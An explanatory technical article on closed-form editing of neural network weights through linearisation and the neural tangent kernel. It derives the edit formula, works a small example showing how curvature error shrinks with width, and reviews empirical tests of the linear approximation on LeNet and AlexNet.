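# Closed-form model editing and the neural tangent kernel: why the linear approximation may fail for small networks

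## What a linearised network is and what it lets an editor calculate

A neural network is a function with adjustable constants called weights, from a handful in a textbook example to billions in a language model. The weights and an input, such as an image or a passage of text, determine the outputs, which are usually scores for the possible answers. To set the weights, a training program measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones (the loss), calculates how the loss would respond to a tiny change in each weight, and shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. The list of these responses, one per weight, is the gradient, and repeating the step many times is gradient descent. Large networks usually go through pretraining on a broad collection of data, which produces general-purpose weights, and then fine-tuning, which continues from those weights on a smaller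 collection chosen for some purpose.

Model editing means changing a network's behaviour after pretraining. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco et al., 2022) uses the term for any such intervention, whether it improves performance on a task, removes a bias or adds new information. Fine-tuning is the standard tool, but the editor discovers its side effects only by testing the network afterwards. A closed-form edit is a weight change that the editor calculates directly from a formula, usually by solving a system of linear equations.

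Real networks have no general formula for calculating the weights that would produce a desired set of outputs, because the weights act in successive layers and the effect of changing one depends on the values of the others. An editor can instead replace the network, near its current weights, with a model in which the weights do not interact, and solve the problem there. Theory about very wide networks (those with many units in each layer) gives a reason to trust this replacement. That theory does not cover small networks, and the replacement may fail for them.

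### The linear approximation and its kernel

Write θ for the list of all the weights and f(x;θ) for the output at input x. Choose a particular set of weights θ₀, the anchor. Linearisation replaces the network by its first-order Taylor expansion in the weights around the anchor:

f(x;θ) ≈ f(x;θ₀) + J(x)(θ − θ₀)

J(x) is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its weights, taken at θ₀. It has one column for each weight and one row for each output, and each row is the gradient of that output. The right-hand side approximates the network as a tangent line approximates a curve. It matches the network at θ₀ and generally becomes less accurate as the weights move away from θ₀. It is linear in the weights, but as a function of the input it can be as complicated as the original network.

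The neural tangent kernel (NTK) is the inner product of two inputs' weight gradients:

k(x,x′) = J(x)J(x′)ᵀ

Suppose an editor moves the weights a small distance ε along the gradient of the output at x′, so that this output rises. The output at x then changes by about ε times k(x,x′). If the kernel value is zero, the step leaves the output at x unchanged, while a large value makes it hard to change the output at one input without also changing it at the other.

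The approach comes from two papers about training rather than editing. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) introduced the kernel and proved that it stays constant during training in the limit of infinite width. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) restated this result in terms of the weights, showing that a sufficiently wide network behaves throughout training like its first-order Taylor expansion around the initial weights. The survey *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Golikov, Pokonechnyy and Korviakov, 2022) points out that the two statements amount to the same assumption, since a kernel that never changes is the kernel of a model linear in its weights. The practice of linearising a trained model is older, and *Fast Adaptation with Linearized Neural Networks* (Maddox, Tang and colleagues, 2021) traces it back to statistical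 methods of the 1990s.

### Deriving the edit

Collect in X every input whose output matters to the edit. That means the inputs to change and also the inputs to preserve. Let y hold the desired outputs, with new values for the inputs to change and the network's present outputs for the inputs to preserve. Stack the Jacobians of all these inputs into one matrix J. The editor wants the weight change Δθ that minimises

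‖y − f(X;θ₀) − JΔθ‖² + λ‖Δθ‖²

The left-hand term is the error that would remain if the linearisation were exact. The right-hand term puts a price λ on moving the weights. Setting the derivative with respect to Δθ to zero gives

λΔθ = Jᵀ(y − f(X;θ₀) − JΔθ)

So Δθ must be Jᵀ times some vector a, with one entry of a for each row of J. Substituting Δθ = Jᵀa leaves a small linear system, (JJᵀ + λI)a = y − f(X;θ₀), and solving it yields the closed-form edit:

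Δθ = Jᵀ(JJᵀ + λI)⁻¹(y − f(X;θ₀))

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The last bracket lists the differences between the outputs the editor wants and the network's current outputs, and the difference is zero for every input whose output should stay the same. JJᵀ is the table of kernel values between all pairs of inputs in X, and multiplying by the inverse corrects for overlap between those inputs. Multiplying by Jᵀ then adds up the inputs' gradients, weighted by the resulting coefficients, to give the weight change. The λI term keeps the inversion stable and the weight change small.

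The inputs to preserve belong in X even though their gaps are zero, because an edit computed without them can change their outputs. Suppose input A should rise by 1 and input B should stay where it is. Each has kernel value 1 with itself, and they have kernel value 0.5 with each other. With λ = 0 and only A in X, the linear model predicts a rise of 1 at A and 0.5 at B. With both in X, the coefficients are 4/3 for A and −2/3 for B, and the model predicts a rise of 1 at A and none at B. The squared length of the weight change increases from 1 to 1.33.

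The squared length of the step depends heavily on how similar the inputs are. With an overlap of 0.99 instead of 0.5, it is about 50. The Taylor expansion is accurate only near the anchor, so the approximation is least reliable when an edit must separate two near-identical inputs. Raising λ shortens the step but makes the edit less exact. At overlap 0.5 and λ = 0.5, the squared length drops to 0.44, but A rises by only 0.625 and B shifts by 0.125.

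As λ goes to zero, the formula gives the minimum-norm edit, which is the smallest weight change that meets every target in the linear model. This requires JJᵀ to be invertible, which is impossible if there are more targets than weights. A network with few parameters may therefore be unable to meet every target when the list of inputs to preserve is long, even if the linearisation is exact. This lack of capacity is a separate problem from error in the linear approximation.

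The system to solve has as many equations as X has target outputs. An equivalent form, (JᵀJ + λI)⁻¹Jᵀ(y − f(X;θ₀)), has as many equations as there are weights. The editor can use whichever is smaller, which for most modern networks is the kernel form. Golikov and colleagues estimate that, without optimisation, the time to build the kernel table grows as the number of weights times the square of the number of examples, and the time to invert it grows as the cube of the number of examples. They consider this practical up to about 10,000 examples and infeasible at 100,000 without further tricks. Maddox and colleagues avoid writing out the full Jacobian, and they handled 100,000 data points and a network of about 800,000 parameters on a single graphics processor in under five minutes.

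### What linearity gives

In a linear model, the effects of edits add. If Δ₁ and Δ₂ are two weight changes from the same anchor, applying both in either order changes the model's output by J(x)Δ₁ + J(x)Δ₂. Adding a weight change and immediately subtracting it restores the old weights in any network, but in a linear one an editor can also add ten edits, subtract the third, and remove exactly that edit's contribution to every output. Subtracting an edit that the network never received changes each output by as much as adding it would, with the opposite sign.

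Edits can still interfere with each other. Suppose one editor raises the output for A by 1 with only A in X, and another raises the output for B by 1 with only B in X. The two edits add exactly, but together they raise both outputs by 1.5 instead of the intended 1. If each editor had listed the other's input among those to preserve, both outputs would have risen by 1.

Side effects are open to calculation before anyone touches the network. For any other input x*, the predicted change is

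J(x*)Δθ = k(x*,X)(JJᵀ + λI)⁻¹(y − f(X;θ₀))

where k(x*,X) lists the kernel values between x* and the inputs in X. An editor could run this over a whole test set and reject the edit if the predicted damage were too great.

An editor can also calculate how difficult an edit will be. In *Neural Fields Encode Adaptation Geometry*, Sinha and Druga (2026) used an objective of the same form, fit error plus a penalty for moving the weights, to predict how hard it would be to adapt a small image-reproducing network to a new image. They prepared one starting network for each class of image, ranked the classes by predicted difficulty, and compared the ranking with the difficulty measured in actual training. On handwritten digits, in the setting with 100 labelled images, the rank correlation was 0.955 for one architecture and 0.853 for another (1 would be perfect agreement). When they gave each network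 the kernel of a different class, the correlations fell to 0.770 and 0.466. This is decent evidence that the Jacobian of an ordinary finite network contains usable information about how that network will respond to training. However, an editor needs to predict the network's outputs, which is harder than predicting a ranking. Sinha and Druga claim exactness only for the linearised problem and treat agreement with real training as an empirical question.

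Finally, a formula gives the end point of retraining on squared error. Under gradient descent in very small steps, a linear model's gaps on the training inputs shrink exponentially, at rates that the kernel table fixes. Lee and colleagues give a formula for the weights at every moment of this process, and the weights converge to the closed-form edit with λ = 0. If training includes a penalty on distance from the starting weights, they converge to the same edit with λ above zero. So in the linear model, fine-tuning on the examples gives the same weights as solving the system.

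An editor can therefore estimate what a model would have become with different training data, without training it again. *On the Low Rank Theory of Data Shapley* (Shin, Rho and Kang, 2026) addresses a problem of this kind. Data Shapley assigns each training example a value by averaging how much it improves the model across many subsets of the data, which would ordinarily require a separate round of fine-tuning for every subset. The paper builds on a method that replaces each round with a kernel solve at the pretrained weights, and it makes those solves smaller.

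Much of machine learning uses losses other than squared error. For these losses, *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (2026) gives a formula for the end point of training a linearised network with a penalty on distance from the start. The formula contains the inverse of a non-linear function, so an editor generally has to compute the end point numerically. Without the penalty, there may be no end point. In experiments with the usual classification loss, Lee and colleagues saw some outputs grow indefinitely.

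### Where to take the expansion

The algebra above holds at any anchor, but how accurately it describes the real network depends on the anchor, and this is where the theory and practice of editing differ.

The theorems apply to randomly initialised networks. Jacot and colleagues draw every weight independently from a Gaussian distribution and let the widths of the hidden layers go to infinity. The kernel then converges to a limit that depends only on the depth, the activation function (the non-linear operation inside each unit) and the variance of the initial weights, and training does not change it. Lee and colleagues add that, for squared error and a small enough learning rate, the real network's outputs stay close to the linearised network's throughout training, with a gap that shrinks as width grows. Training in which a network stays near its linearisation is called the linear regime,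 lazy training or kernel behaviour.

Most editing starts from pretrained weights, which are not independent Gaussian draws. In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) note that the kernel is well defined at any weights, but that the standard proof that it stays constant does not cover pretrained ones. They prove a substitute, which still needs infinite width and also assumes that an infinitely wide pretrained model with a suitable prompt would already solve the new task. *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026), a paper on parameter-efficient fine-tuning, also distinguishes between random initialisation, for which there are theorems, and pretrained language models, for which there is only experimental support.

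When a network is linearised at its pretrained weights, staying close to those weights might substitute for width. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) bounds the distance between a fine-tuned model and its linearised counterpart when training penalises distance from the pretrained weights. This penalty plays the same role as λ in the closed-form edit. If closeness can substitute for width, the size of the edit may matter as much as the size of the network.

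A third possible anchor is the fine-tuned model, or more generally the weights at the end of whatever training the editor wants to adjust. It is a natural choice for removing something the model learned during that training. Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, discusses the conjecture that the kernel at the end of training can describe what a network has learned even when training left the linear regime, as it usually does in realistic models. Experiments have supported this in some situations, but Lin adds that nobody yet understands in general when it holds.

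The empirical kernel is computed from the Jacobian of an actual network at its current weights, so it depends on the choice of anchor. The infinite-width kernel is the theoretical limit, and one can compute it from the architecture without having a network. An editor needs the empirical kernel, if only because the formula for Δθ begins with Jᵀ and the infinite-width limit has no particular weights to change. The empirical kernel was also more accurate for finite networks in the comparisons that Lee and colleagues ran from random initialisation.

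If the editor changes only the last layer, and that layer simply forms weighted sums of the activations beneath it, the output is already linear in the weights being edited. The network and its linearisation are then identical, as Lee and colleagues observe. This holds at any width, so any claim that closed-form editing fails on small networks must concern edits that change earlier layers.

### Task vectors and two ways to use a linearised model

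Much editing in practice involves no formula for the weight change. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tune a pretrained model on a task in the ordinary way and then subtract the pretrained weights from the fine-tuned ones. The difference is the task vector:

τ = θ_fine-tuned − θ_pretrained

Task arithmetic adds task vectors to the pretrained weights to give the model abilities, or subtracts them to remove abilities. The editor usually first multiplies the vectors by a scaling factor tuned on held-out data. In a linear model, the output changes from each vector would add up exactly. This is not guaranteed in a real network, and *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that interactions between task vectors can produce behaviour that simple linear models do not predict. The success of task arithmetic was one reason to suspect that fine-tuning happens in the linear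 regime.

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, set out to test the suspicion, and in doing so used linearised models in two ways that are easy to confuse. Post-hoc linearisation takes a task vector from ordinary fine-tuning and inserts it into the linearised model:

f_lin(x;θ₀ + τ) = f(x;θ₀) + J(x)τ

Post-hoc linearisation is mainly a way to check whether fine-tuning stayed in the linear regime. If it did, the linearised model should perform about as well as the fine-tuned network. If the linearised model does much worse, the fine-tuning relied on effects that the expansion leaves out.

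Linearised fine-tuning adjusts θ to train f_lin from the outset, instead of the original network. Because f_lin is linear in the weights by construction, the effects of the resulting task vectors on its outputs add exactly. These vectors differ from those that ordinary fine-tuning produces because they are optimised for the linear model. Exact addition is guaranteed only if the linearised model is also used after training, which Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues report increases computation by a constant factor.

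Even then, exact addition does not prevent interference, for the same reason that A and B both ended up at 1.5. An editor would also like weight disentanglement, the property that each task vector changes outputs only on its own task's inputs. Linearity does not imply this property. *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (2026) adds a penalty to linearised fine-tuning to encourage it.

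Closed-form editing reverses the direction of post-hoc linearisation. The editor calculates Δθ in the linear model and applies it to the real, non-linear network. The curvature error is the difference between the edit's actual effect there and the effect the linearisation predicts. For a single edit, the expansion has to hold over the whole length of Δθ. For a series of edits calculated from one Jacobian, the gradients must also stay close to their values at the anchor, which is the other half of the definition of kernel behaviour that Malladi and colleagues use. Both conditions hold for an infinitely wide network that starts from random weights. For a finite network with pretrained weights, especially a small one, when they hold is an empirical question.

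## A four-unit network worked by hand, and what width changes

A network with eight weights is small enough to edit by hand and to compare with its linearisation number by number. It has one hidden layer of m units and no activation function. Unit i multiplies the input x by a weight bᵢ. The output multiplies that result by a second weight aᵢ, adds up the units and divides by √m:

f(x) = (1/√m)(a₁b₁ + … + aₘbₘ)x = (1/√m)(a·b)x

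The network's output is linear in x but not in the weights, because each aᵢ multiplies a bᵢ, and a linearisation ignores the effect of changing both at once. Dividing by √m keeps the kernel the same size however many units there are. *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023) uses a minimal model of the same kind to explain training at high learning rates.

### The same edit at width 4 and at width 400

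When x = 1, the derivative of the output with respect to aᵢ is bᵢ/√m, and with respect to bᵢ it is aᵢ/√m. The kernel value K of this input with itself is the sum of the squares of these 2m derivatives. If every weight is +1 or −1, each square is 1/m, so K = 2 at any width.

When m = 4, a = (1, 1, 1, 1) and b = (1, 1, 1, −1), the dot product a·b is 2 and the output is 1. Suppose an editor wants to raise the output by 4, to 5. For a single input and λ = 0, the closed-form edit is the gradient times 4/K, or twice the gradient. That gives Δa = b and Δb = a. Both vectors become (2, 2, 2, 0), their dot product is 12, and the output is 6.

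In the linearisation, each of the four products aᵢbᵢ rises by 2. In the real network, the first three go from 1 to 4, a rise of 3, and the fourth goes from −1 to 0, a rise of 1. The total rise in the real network is therefore larger by 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2, and dividing by √4 gives the curvature error of 1. The edit also sets both of the fourth unit's weights to zero, which makes its derivatives zero, so no later gradient-based edit can bring it back into use.

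If the editor applies the same weight change again, the output reaches 13, while the linear prediction is 9. The first application raises the output by 5 and the second by 7. Subtracting the change from the original weights gives an output of −2, while the linear prediction is −3.

A network with m = 400 also starts with an output of 1 if aᵢ and bᵢ have the same sign in 210 units and opposite signs in the other 190, because then a·b = 20 and 20/√400 = 1. The kernel is still 2, but the formula now changes each weight by 0.1 instead of 1.

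| Weight change | Linear prediction | Output at m = 4 | Output at m = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied once | 5 | 6 | 5.01 |
| Applied twice | 9 | 13 | 9.04 |
| Subtracted | −3 | −2 | −2.99 |

### Deriving the error

For a general request δ, let c = δ/(K√m). The closed-form edit is then Δa = cb and Δb = ca, and the new output is

(1/√m)(a + cb)·(b + ca) = (1/√m)[a·b + c(‖a‖² + ‖b‖²) + c²a·b]

The first term is the old output f₀. Since ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² = mK, the second term is exactly δ. The third term is the curvature error:

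error = c²f₀ = δ²f₀/(mK²)

The error is proportional to the square of the requested change, so doubling the request quadruples the error, from 1 to 4 in the four-unit network, and reversing the request does not change the error's sign. The error is also inversely proportional to the width. For a requested change of 4, it is 25% of the request at m = 4 and 0.25% at m = 400. The error would also be 0.25% in the four-unit network if the requested change were 0.04.

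The edit has the same length at both widths, √(δ²/K) = √8 ≈ 2.83. The length of the whole weight vector is √(2m), which is 2.83 at m = 4 and 28.3 at m = 400. The edit therefore moves the weight vector by 100% of its length in the small network and by 10% in the large one.

The common explanation of the linear regime, that the weights of a wide network barely move, is true only of each weight separately, as Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020) point out in *On the linearity of large non-linear models*. The length of the total change must be at least the gap between the present and desired output divided by the largest gradient norm along the way, and this lower bound does not shrink with width. St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025), in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, likewise found that in heavily overparameterised networks the change in each hidden unit's activation vanishes as width grows,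 but the combined norm of the changes does not.

The edit also changes the kernel, which rises from 2 to 6 at m = 4 but only from 2 to 2.04 at m = 400. An editor who reapplies the old weight change at m = 4 is therefore using badly outdated gradients. If the editor recalculates them at the output of 6, a new closed-form edit with a target change of −1 has an error of 6/(4 × 36), or about 0.04, so the network ends at 5.04. Two solves thus nearly eliminate the small network's error, but the total weight change no longer comes from a single linear model, so its effects are not guaranteed to add to those of other edits.

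### A bound for any network

Most networks have no exact formula like this one, but Taylor's theorem gives a limit. Let H be the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of one output with respect to every pair of weights. Its norm ‖H‖ measures the strongest curvature in any direction. The curvature error then satisfies

|error| ≤ ½ · max‖H‖ · ‖Δθ‖²

where the maximum is over the straight line from the old weights to the new ones.

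In the worked example, the only non-zero second derivatives are those taken with respect to an aᵢ and its own bᵢ, and each is 1/√m. The Hessian norm is therefore 0.5 at m = 4 and 0.05 at m = 400. With a squared edit length of 8, the bound is 2 for the small network and 0.2 for the large one, while the actual errors were 1 and 0.01. The bound fell by a factor of 10 and the error by a factor of 100.

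The difference comes from the direction of the edit. The bound allows for the worst case, in which Δa and Δb are parallel. In the example, the cosine of the angle between them was 0.5 at m = 4 and 0.05 at m = 400. If a and b had been identical, the error would have equalled the bound at both widths. Random weights are rarely so closely aligned in a wide network, but edits make them more aligned. After a single edit, a and b are identical in the four-unit network, and at m = 400 the cosine has risen from 0.05 to about 0.25. The faster 1/m rate may therefore not hold when editing starts from trained weights.

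Liu and colleagues proved that the 1/√m scaling of the Hessian is general. Their simplest case is a network with one hidden layer, a smooth activation function and fixed output weights of ±1. No two hidden weights interact, so the Hessian norm is the largest curvature of any single unit, which is of order 1/√m. The squared length of the gradient is a sum over all m units of terms of order 1/m, so it stays of order 1 as the network widens.

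Liu and colleagues extend this to deep fully connected, convolutional and residual networks with random Gaussian weights. Within any fixed distance of the initial weights, the Hessian norm shrinks as 1/√m, up to logarithmic factors, where m is the width of the narrowest hidden layer. A network with millions of parameters can therefore count as small for this purpose if one of its hidden layers is narrow. They also show that inserting a bottleneck layer generally destroys the near-linearity, even when that layer is linear.

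Their theorem also requires a linear output layer, because a non-linear function on the output adds a curvature term that does not shrink with width. Classifiers usually end in such a function, the softmax, which converts the raw scores (logits) into probabilities. An editor should therefore set targets for the logits rather than the probabilities.

The bound becomes easier to use for a single target with λ = 0, where ‖Δθ‖² = δ²/K. The error as a fraction of the requested change is then at most half of

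κ = |δ| · ‖H‖ / K

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2019), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, arrived at the same quantity as a test for lazy training, which they expect when κ is much less than 1. In the worked example, κ is 1 at m = 4 and 0.1 at m = 400. Usefully, κ is defined without reference to width. A network is easy to edit when the requested change is small, the curvature is low or the gradient is large, and increasing width is one way to reduce κ.

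When an edit has several targets, overlap between inputs can raise the error bound more than added width lowers it. Separating two inputs with a kernel overlap of 0.99 took a squared edit length of about 50, compared with 1 for changing one of them alone. The Hessian norm falls only as 1/√m, where m is the width, so keeping the bound the same would take a network about 2,500 times as wide.

### Depth and random variation

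How well the infinite-width theory describes a network depends on its width relative to its depth. The constants in Liu and colleagues' bound can grow exponentially with the number of layers, and *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) derives finite-width corrections that scale with the ratio of depth to width. By this measure, a network with 50 layers of 100 units is much further from the infinite-width theory than one with two layers of 100 units.

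The kernel can also differ between networks of the same finite width. In the worked example, K was exactly 2 only because every weight was ±1. If the weights were drawn from a standard Gaussian, K would still average 2, but its standard deviation would be 2/√m, which is 1 at m = 4 and 0.1 at m = 400. A four-unit network could easily have K = 1. The same requested change in output would then require an edit with twice the squared length, and the error would be four times as large for the same starting output.

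*Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019) showed that this randomness persists in very wide networks if they are also very deep. Seleznova and Kutyniok (2022), in *Neural Tangent Kernel Beyond the Infinite-Width Limit*, worked out exact formulas for networks with ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero. The result depends on the variance of the initial weights. Low variance makes gradients shrink as they pass back through the layers (the ordered phase), and high variance makes them grow (the chaotic phase). The border between the two phases is called the edge of chaos.

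Let r be the ratio of depth to width. In the chaotic phase, as depth and width grow together, the mean of the squared kernel value divided by the square of its mean approaches

(e^{5r}/2r) · [1 − (1 − e^{−4r})/4r]

The same expression holds at the edge of chaos when the input dimension is small compared with the width. At r = 0.01, as with five layers of 500 units, it implies a standard deviation of about 19% of the mean. This rises to 67% at r = 0.1 and to more than seven times the mean at r = 1. In the ordered phase, the variation disappears in the limit.

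An editor works with the empirical kernel, so this randomness is not in itself an error. The kernel also changes as the weights change, which is the more serious problem. At the edge of chaos, the expected relative change in the kernel after one step of gradient descent grows exponentially with r. Seleznova and Kutyniok conclude that the kernel of a deep network can stay roughly constant during training only in the ordered phase.

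However, the infinite-width kernel can be corrected for modest widths. In *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams*, Guillen, Misof and Gerken (2026) calculated the first correction, a term proportional to 1/width. The corrected values matched averages over randomly sampled networks at widths of about 20 and above. For ReLU networks, they also proved that the average kernel value of an input with itself needs no correction at any width. Both results concern averages at initialisation, but an editor works with a single network, whose kernel may be far from the average.

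### The number of independent directions

An edit can meet at most P independent targets, where P is the number of weights and each output at each input counts as one target. A network with 1,000 weights and ten outputs can therefore have all its outputs set freely on at most 100 inputs.

The true limit is the rank of the Jacobian, which Chizat and colleagues describe as the effective number of parameters. It can be far below P. The worked example has eight weights but a rank of 1. Its output at x = 2 is always twice its output at x = 1, so the kernel table for those two inputs, with rows (2, 4) and (4, 8), has no inverse. No edit can change one output without changing the other. The 400-unit version has 800 weights and the same limitation.

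When the number of targets exceeds the rank of the Jacobian, the closed-form edit with a small λ gives a least-squares compromise. Even if the linearisation predicts its result very accurately, a better set of weights may exist further away. Chizat and colleagues prove that training in the lazy regime can end in a local minimum of this kind when there are too few parameters. They also observed this in simulations with 50 hidden units and 100-dimensional inputs, where training that left the linear regime reached better solutions. Recalculating the Jacobian, which nearly corrected the error in the four-unit network, does not fix this kind of failure.

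### Making a small network linear, and a wide one non-linear

Chizat and colleagues argue that the linear regime comes from an often implicit choice of scale, and that almost any model can enter it. Multiplying a model's output by α scales the gradient and the Hessian by α and K by α², so for a fixed gap κ shrinks as 1/α. If the training target is fixed, the initial output must also be near zero, because otherwise the scaling enlarges the gap too.

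An editor can meet that condition for a trained network by keeping a frozen copy of it and amplifying only the change:

g(x;θ) = f(x;θ₀) + α[f(x;θ) − f(x;θ₀)]

At the anchor, g and f agree. If we again request a rise of 4 from the four-unit network, now with α = 100, each weight moves by 0.01, the original output f goes from 1 to 1.0401, and g goes from 1 to 5.01. This result previously took 400 units. The method requires a second run of the network for every input. It also nearly gives up the original network, because as α grows, α times the term in brackets becomes a numerical estimate of the derivative, and g becomes the linearised model.

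Chizat and colleagues demonstrated the effect of scale in a ReLU network with 20 hidden units and 15 training points. They set the initial output to zero and varied the size of the initial weights, which in such a network has the same effect as varying α. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the units moved far and aligned with the three directions that had generated the data. With a standard deviation of 2, the network fitted the points almost perfectly while its weights hardly moved. In a similar test with 50 units and 100-dimensional inputs, the error on new data rose with the scale until it matched that of the linearised model. They also found a loss of accuracy in standard image classifiers.

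Liu and colleagues object that scaling does not explain why wide networks become linear. Under the usual initialisation, the starting output is not close to zero, and the network becomes linear over a region of fixed size instead of staying very near its starting point. The worked example supports this distinction, since going from 4 to 400 units left the edit length at 2.83, while multiplying the output by 100 cut it to 0.028. Either change is enough to make a single edit accurate, though.

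Under a different scaling, widening the network doesn't reduce the error. Suppose the worked example divides by m instead of √m, which theorists call mean-field scaling. If a and b are identical, with every weight ±1, the output is 1 at every width. The kernel is now 2/m, so the closed-form edit for a rise of 4 is Δa = 2b and Δb = 2a. Every weight triples, and the output becomes 9 instead of 5, whatever the width. A randomly initialised network of this kind would start with an output near zero, so the example represents a network that has already learned something.

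*Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (Yang and Hu, 2020) proves a general version of this contrast. The theorem covers all the ways of scaling the weights, their initial variance and the learning rate by powers of the width. If training is stable and changes the output at all, in the infinite-width limit either the network follows a fixed kernel or its internal representations (its features) change, but not both. The scaling of Jacot and colleagues leads to a fixed kernel, and so does the standard scaling in common software if the learning rate is low enough to keep training stable. Features change under the mean-field scaling and under μP, the maximal update parametrisation, which Yang and Hu designed to let every layer change as much as possible without the outputs growing without bound. The theorem assumes smooth activation functions and a training time that does not grow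 with width.

In the fixed-kernel limit, pretraining gives no advantage over random weights when the user replaces the output layer and trains on a new task, which matters directly for editing. If a pretrained model is useful for new tasks, pretraining has therefore had an effect that the infinite-width kernel theory leaves out. St-Arnaud and colleagues think the division into two regimes is too simple, because the combined change in the hidden units is not negligible even under the kernel scaling. Neither view establishes how close to linear a network is around its pretrained weights.

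The learning rate also affects whether a closed-form edit reproduces fine-tuning. For one target and a loss of half the squared error, the closed-form edit is a single gradient step of size 1/K. In the linear model, any step size above 2/K makes the gap grow. *The large learning rate phase of deep learning* (2020) describes how real networks can still converge with such steps. The loss rises at first, and training converges after the weights move to a region with lower curvature. This happens in very wide networks too, and the linearisation then does not predict the final weights.

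### Classification losses

The theorems about constant kernels mostly assume squared error. Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct answer. With two classes and one logit f, the loss on an example of the positive class is ln(1 + e^{−f}). This loss keeps falling as f rises and never reaches zero, so its gradient always pushes toward a higher logit.

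The error formula shows why this is a problem at any width. At m = 400, raising the output by 4 gave an error of 0.01, but raising it by 40 would give an error of 1. A wider network's logits can grow further before the linearisation fails, but if they never stop growing, it will still fail eventually.

Yu, Tian and Chen (2025), in *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems*, proved a version of this by contradiction for fully connected and residual ReLU networks. If the empirical kernel stayed close to its infinite-width limit throughout training, the loss would go to zero and the logits to infinity. The weights and the kernel would then have to grow without bound, so the kernel could not have stayed close. At some point in training, the empirical kernel must therefore differ from the limit by at least s/(2n²), where n is the number of training examples and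 s is the smallest eigenvalue of the limiting kernel table.

This minimum does not depend on width, but it is small, only s/72 with six examples. The theorem rules out convergence at all times but does not show that the departure is large, and Yu and colleagues leave open whether the kernel goes to infinity. Their experiments suggest substantial drift. They trained a network with 2,000 units per layer on six points for 10,000 passes through the data. They also trained one with 500 units per layer for 100,000 passes to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. In both networks, the kernel kept moving away from its early values. Fine-tuning runs are usually far shorter, and wide networks stay close to the limit early in training.

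*The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* identifies two ways to restore the linear regime. One is to add a penalty of ½β‖θ − θ₀‖² to the loss. For any β above zero, the logits of a wide enough network and its linearisation then differ by at most a constant times (log m)^c/√m, where c depends on the architecture. This holds with high probability over the random initial weights, for every input and throughout training. It holds partly because the total loss cannot rise above its starting value L₀, which keeps the weights within √(2L₀/β) of θ₀. By the curvature bound, the Hessian norm within a fixed distance of θ₀ shrinks as width grows. A weaker penalty lets the weights move further, so the network must be wider.

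The other way, label smoothing, needs no penalty but requires every class to have a positive target probability. With two classes, a target of 90% instead of 100% makes the best logit ln 9, or about 2.2, rather than infinite.

The paper repeated the odd-and-even digit experiment to compare the two. With ordinary labels the kernel diverged, as Yu and colleagues had found. With label smoothing it settled, but noticeably far from its starting value. With β = 0.01 it stayed almost constant, even at fairly low width. This last result is encouraging for small networks, although the theorem covers only wide networks with random initial weights.

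The penalty must pull the weights towards the anchor. Ordinary weight decay pulls them towards zero, and *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (2020) reports that it can break the match between networks and kernel methods even at large widths. In the worked example, shrinking every weight by 10% lowers the kernel from 2 to 1.62, whether there are 4 units or 400. *On the training dynamics of deep networks with L₂ regularization* (2020) found that under weight decay the kernel of an infinitely wide network decays exponentially, but slowly enough that training follows the linear model at first. *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks* (2022) reports that both the kernel and the output of an infinitely wide ReLU-type network under this scaling go to zero if training continues indefinitely.

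## How far real networks depart from their linear approximation

Researchers have tested the linear approximation on real networks mainly by training them from random weights and comparing the results with the linearisation or with a fixed kernel. None of these experiments involves editing a model. Learning a dataset from scratch requires much larger changes in output than a typical edit, so a network that leaves the linear regime during training may still follow its linearisation under a small edit.

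### LeNet and AlexNet against their linearisations

Samarin, Roth and Belius (2020), in *On the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel*, tested two well-known image classifiers, LeNet (about 60,000 weights) and AlexNet (about 60 million). They trained each network and its linearisation at the random starting weights, and compared their accuracy on new images. They repeated this with wider versions, multiplying the number of units in each fully connected layer and channels (the equivalent of units) in each convolutional layer by the same factor. The images came from MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and ten classes of snake from the larger ImageNet collection.

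| Network and images | Widened by | Linearised accuracy, standard → widened | Network accuracy, standard → widened | Gap in points, standard → widened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | ×60 | 93.2% → 98.9% | 99.2% → 99.4% | 6.0 → 0.5 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | ×60 | 42.3% → 65.6% | 62.5% → 78.8% | 20.2 → 13.2 |
| AlexNet, snakes | ×4 | 35.2% → 39.2% | 53.8% → 57.0% | 18.6 → 17.8 |

At standard width, the linearised LeNet did about as well on MNIST as logistic regression, which has no hidden layers. Widening nearly closed the gap between the network and its linearisation on MNIST, but removed only about a third of the gap on CIFAR-10. When AlexNet was made four times wider, the gap narrowed by 0.8 points, which is four images in a test set of 500. Each figure also comes from a single run, so the AlexNet result is no real evidence that the extra width helps.

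A small network departs further from its linearisation than a widened version does on the same task. But AlexNet has a thousand times as many weights as LeNet, and its linearisation fell short by about as much as LeNet's did on CIFAR-10. An ordinary large network trained from scratch can therefore also be far from the linear regime. In a follow-up, *Feature learning and random features in standard finite-width convolutional neural networks*, Samarin, Roth and Belius (2022) found larger gaps on harder classification tasks.

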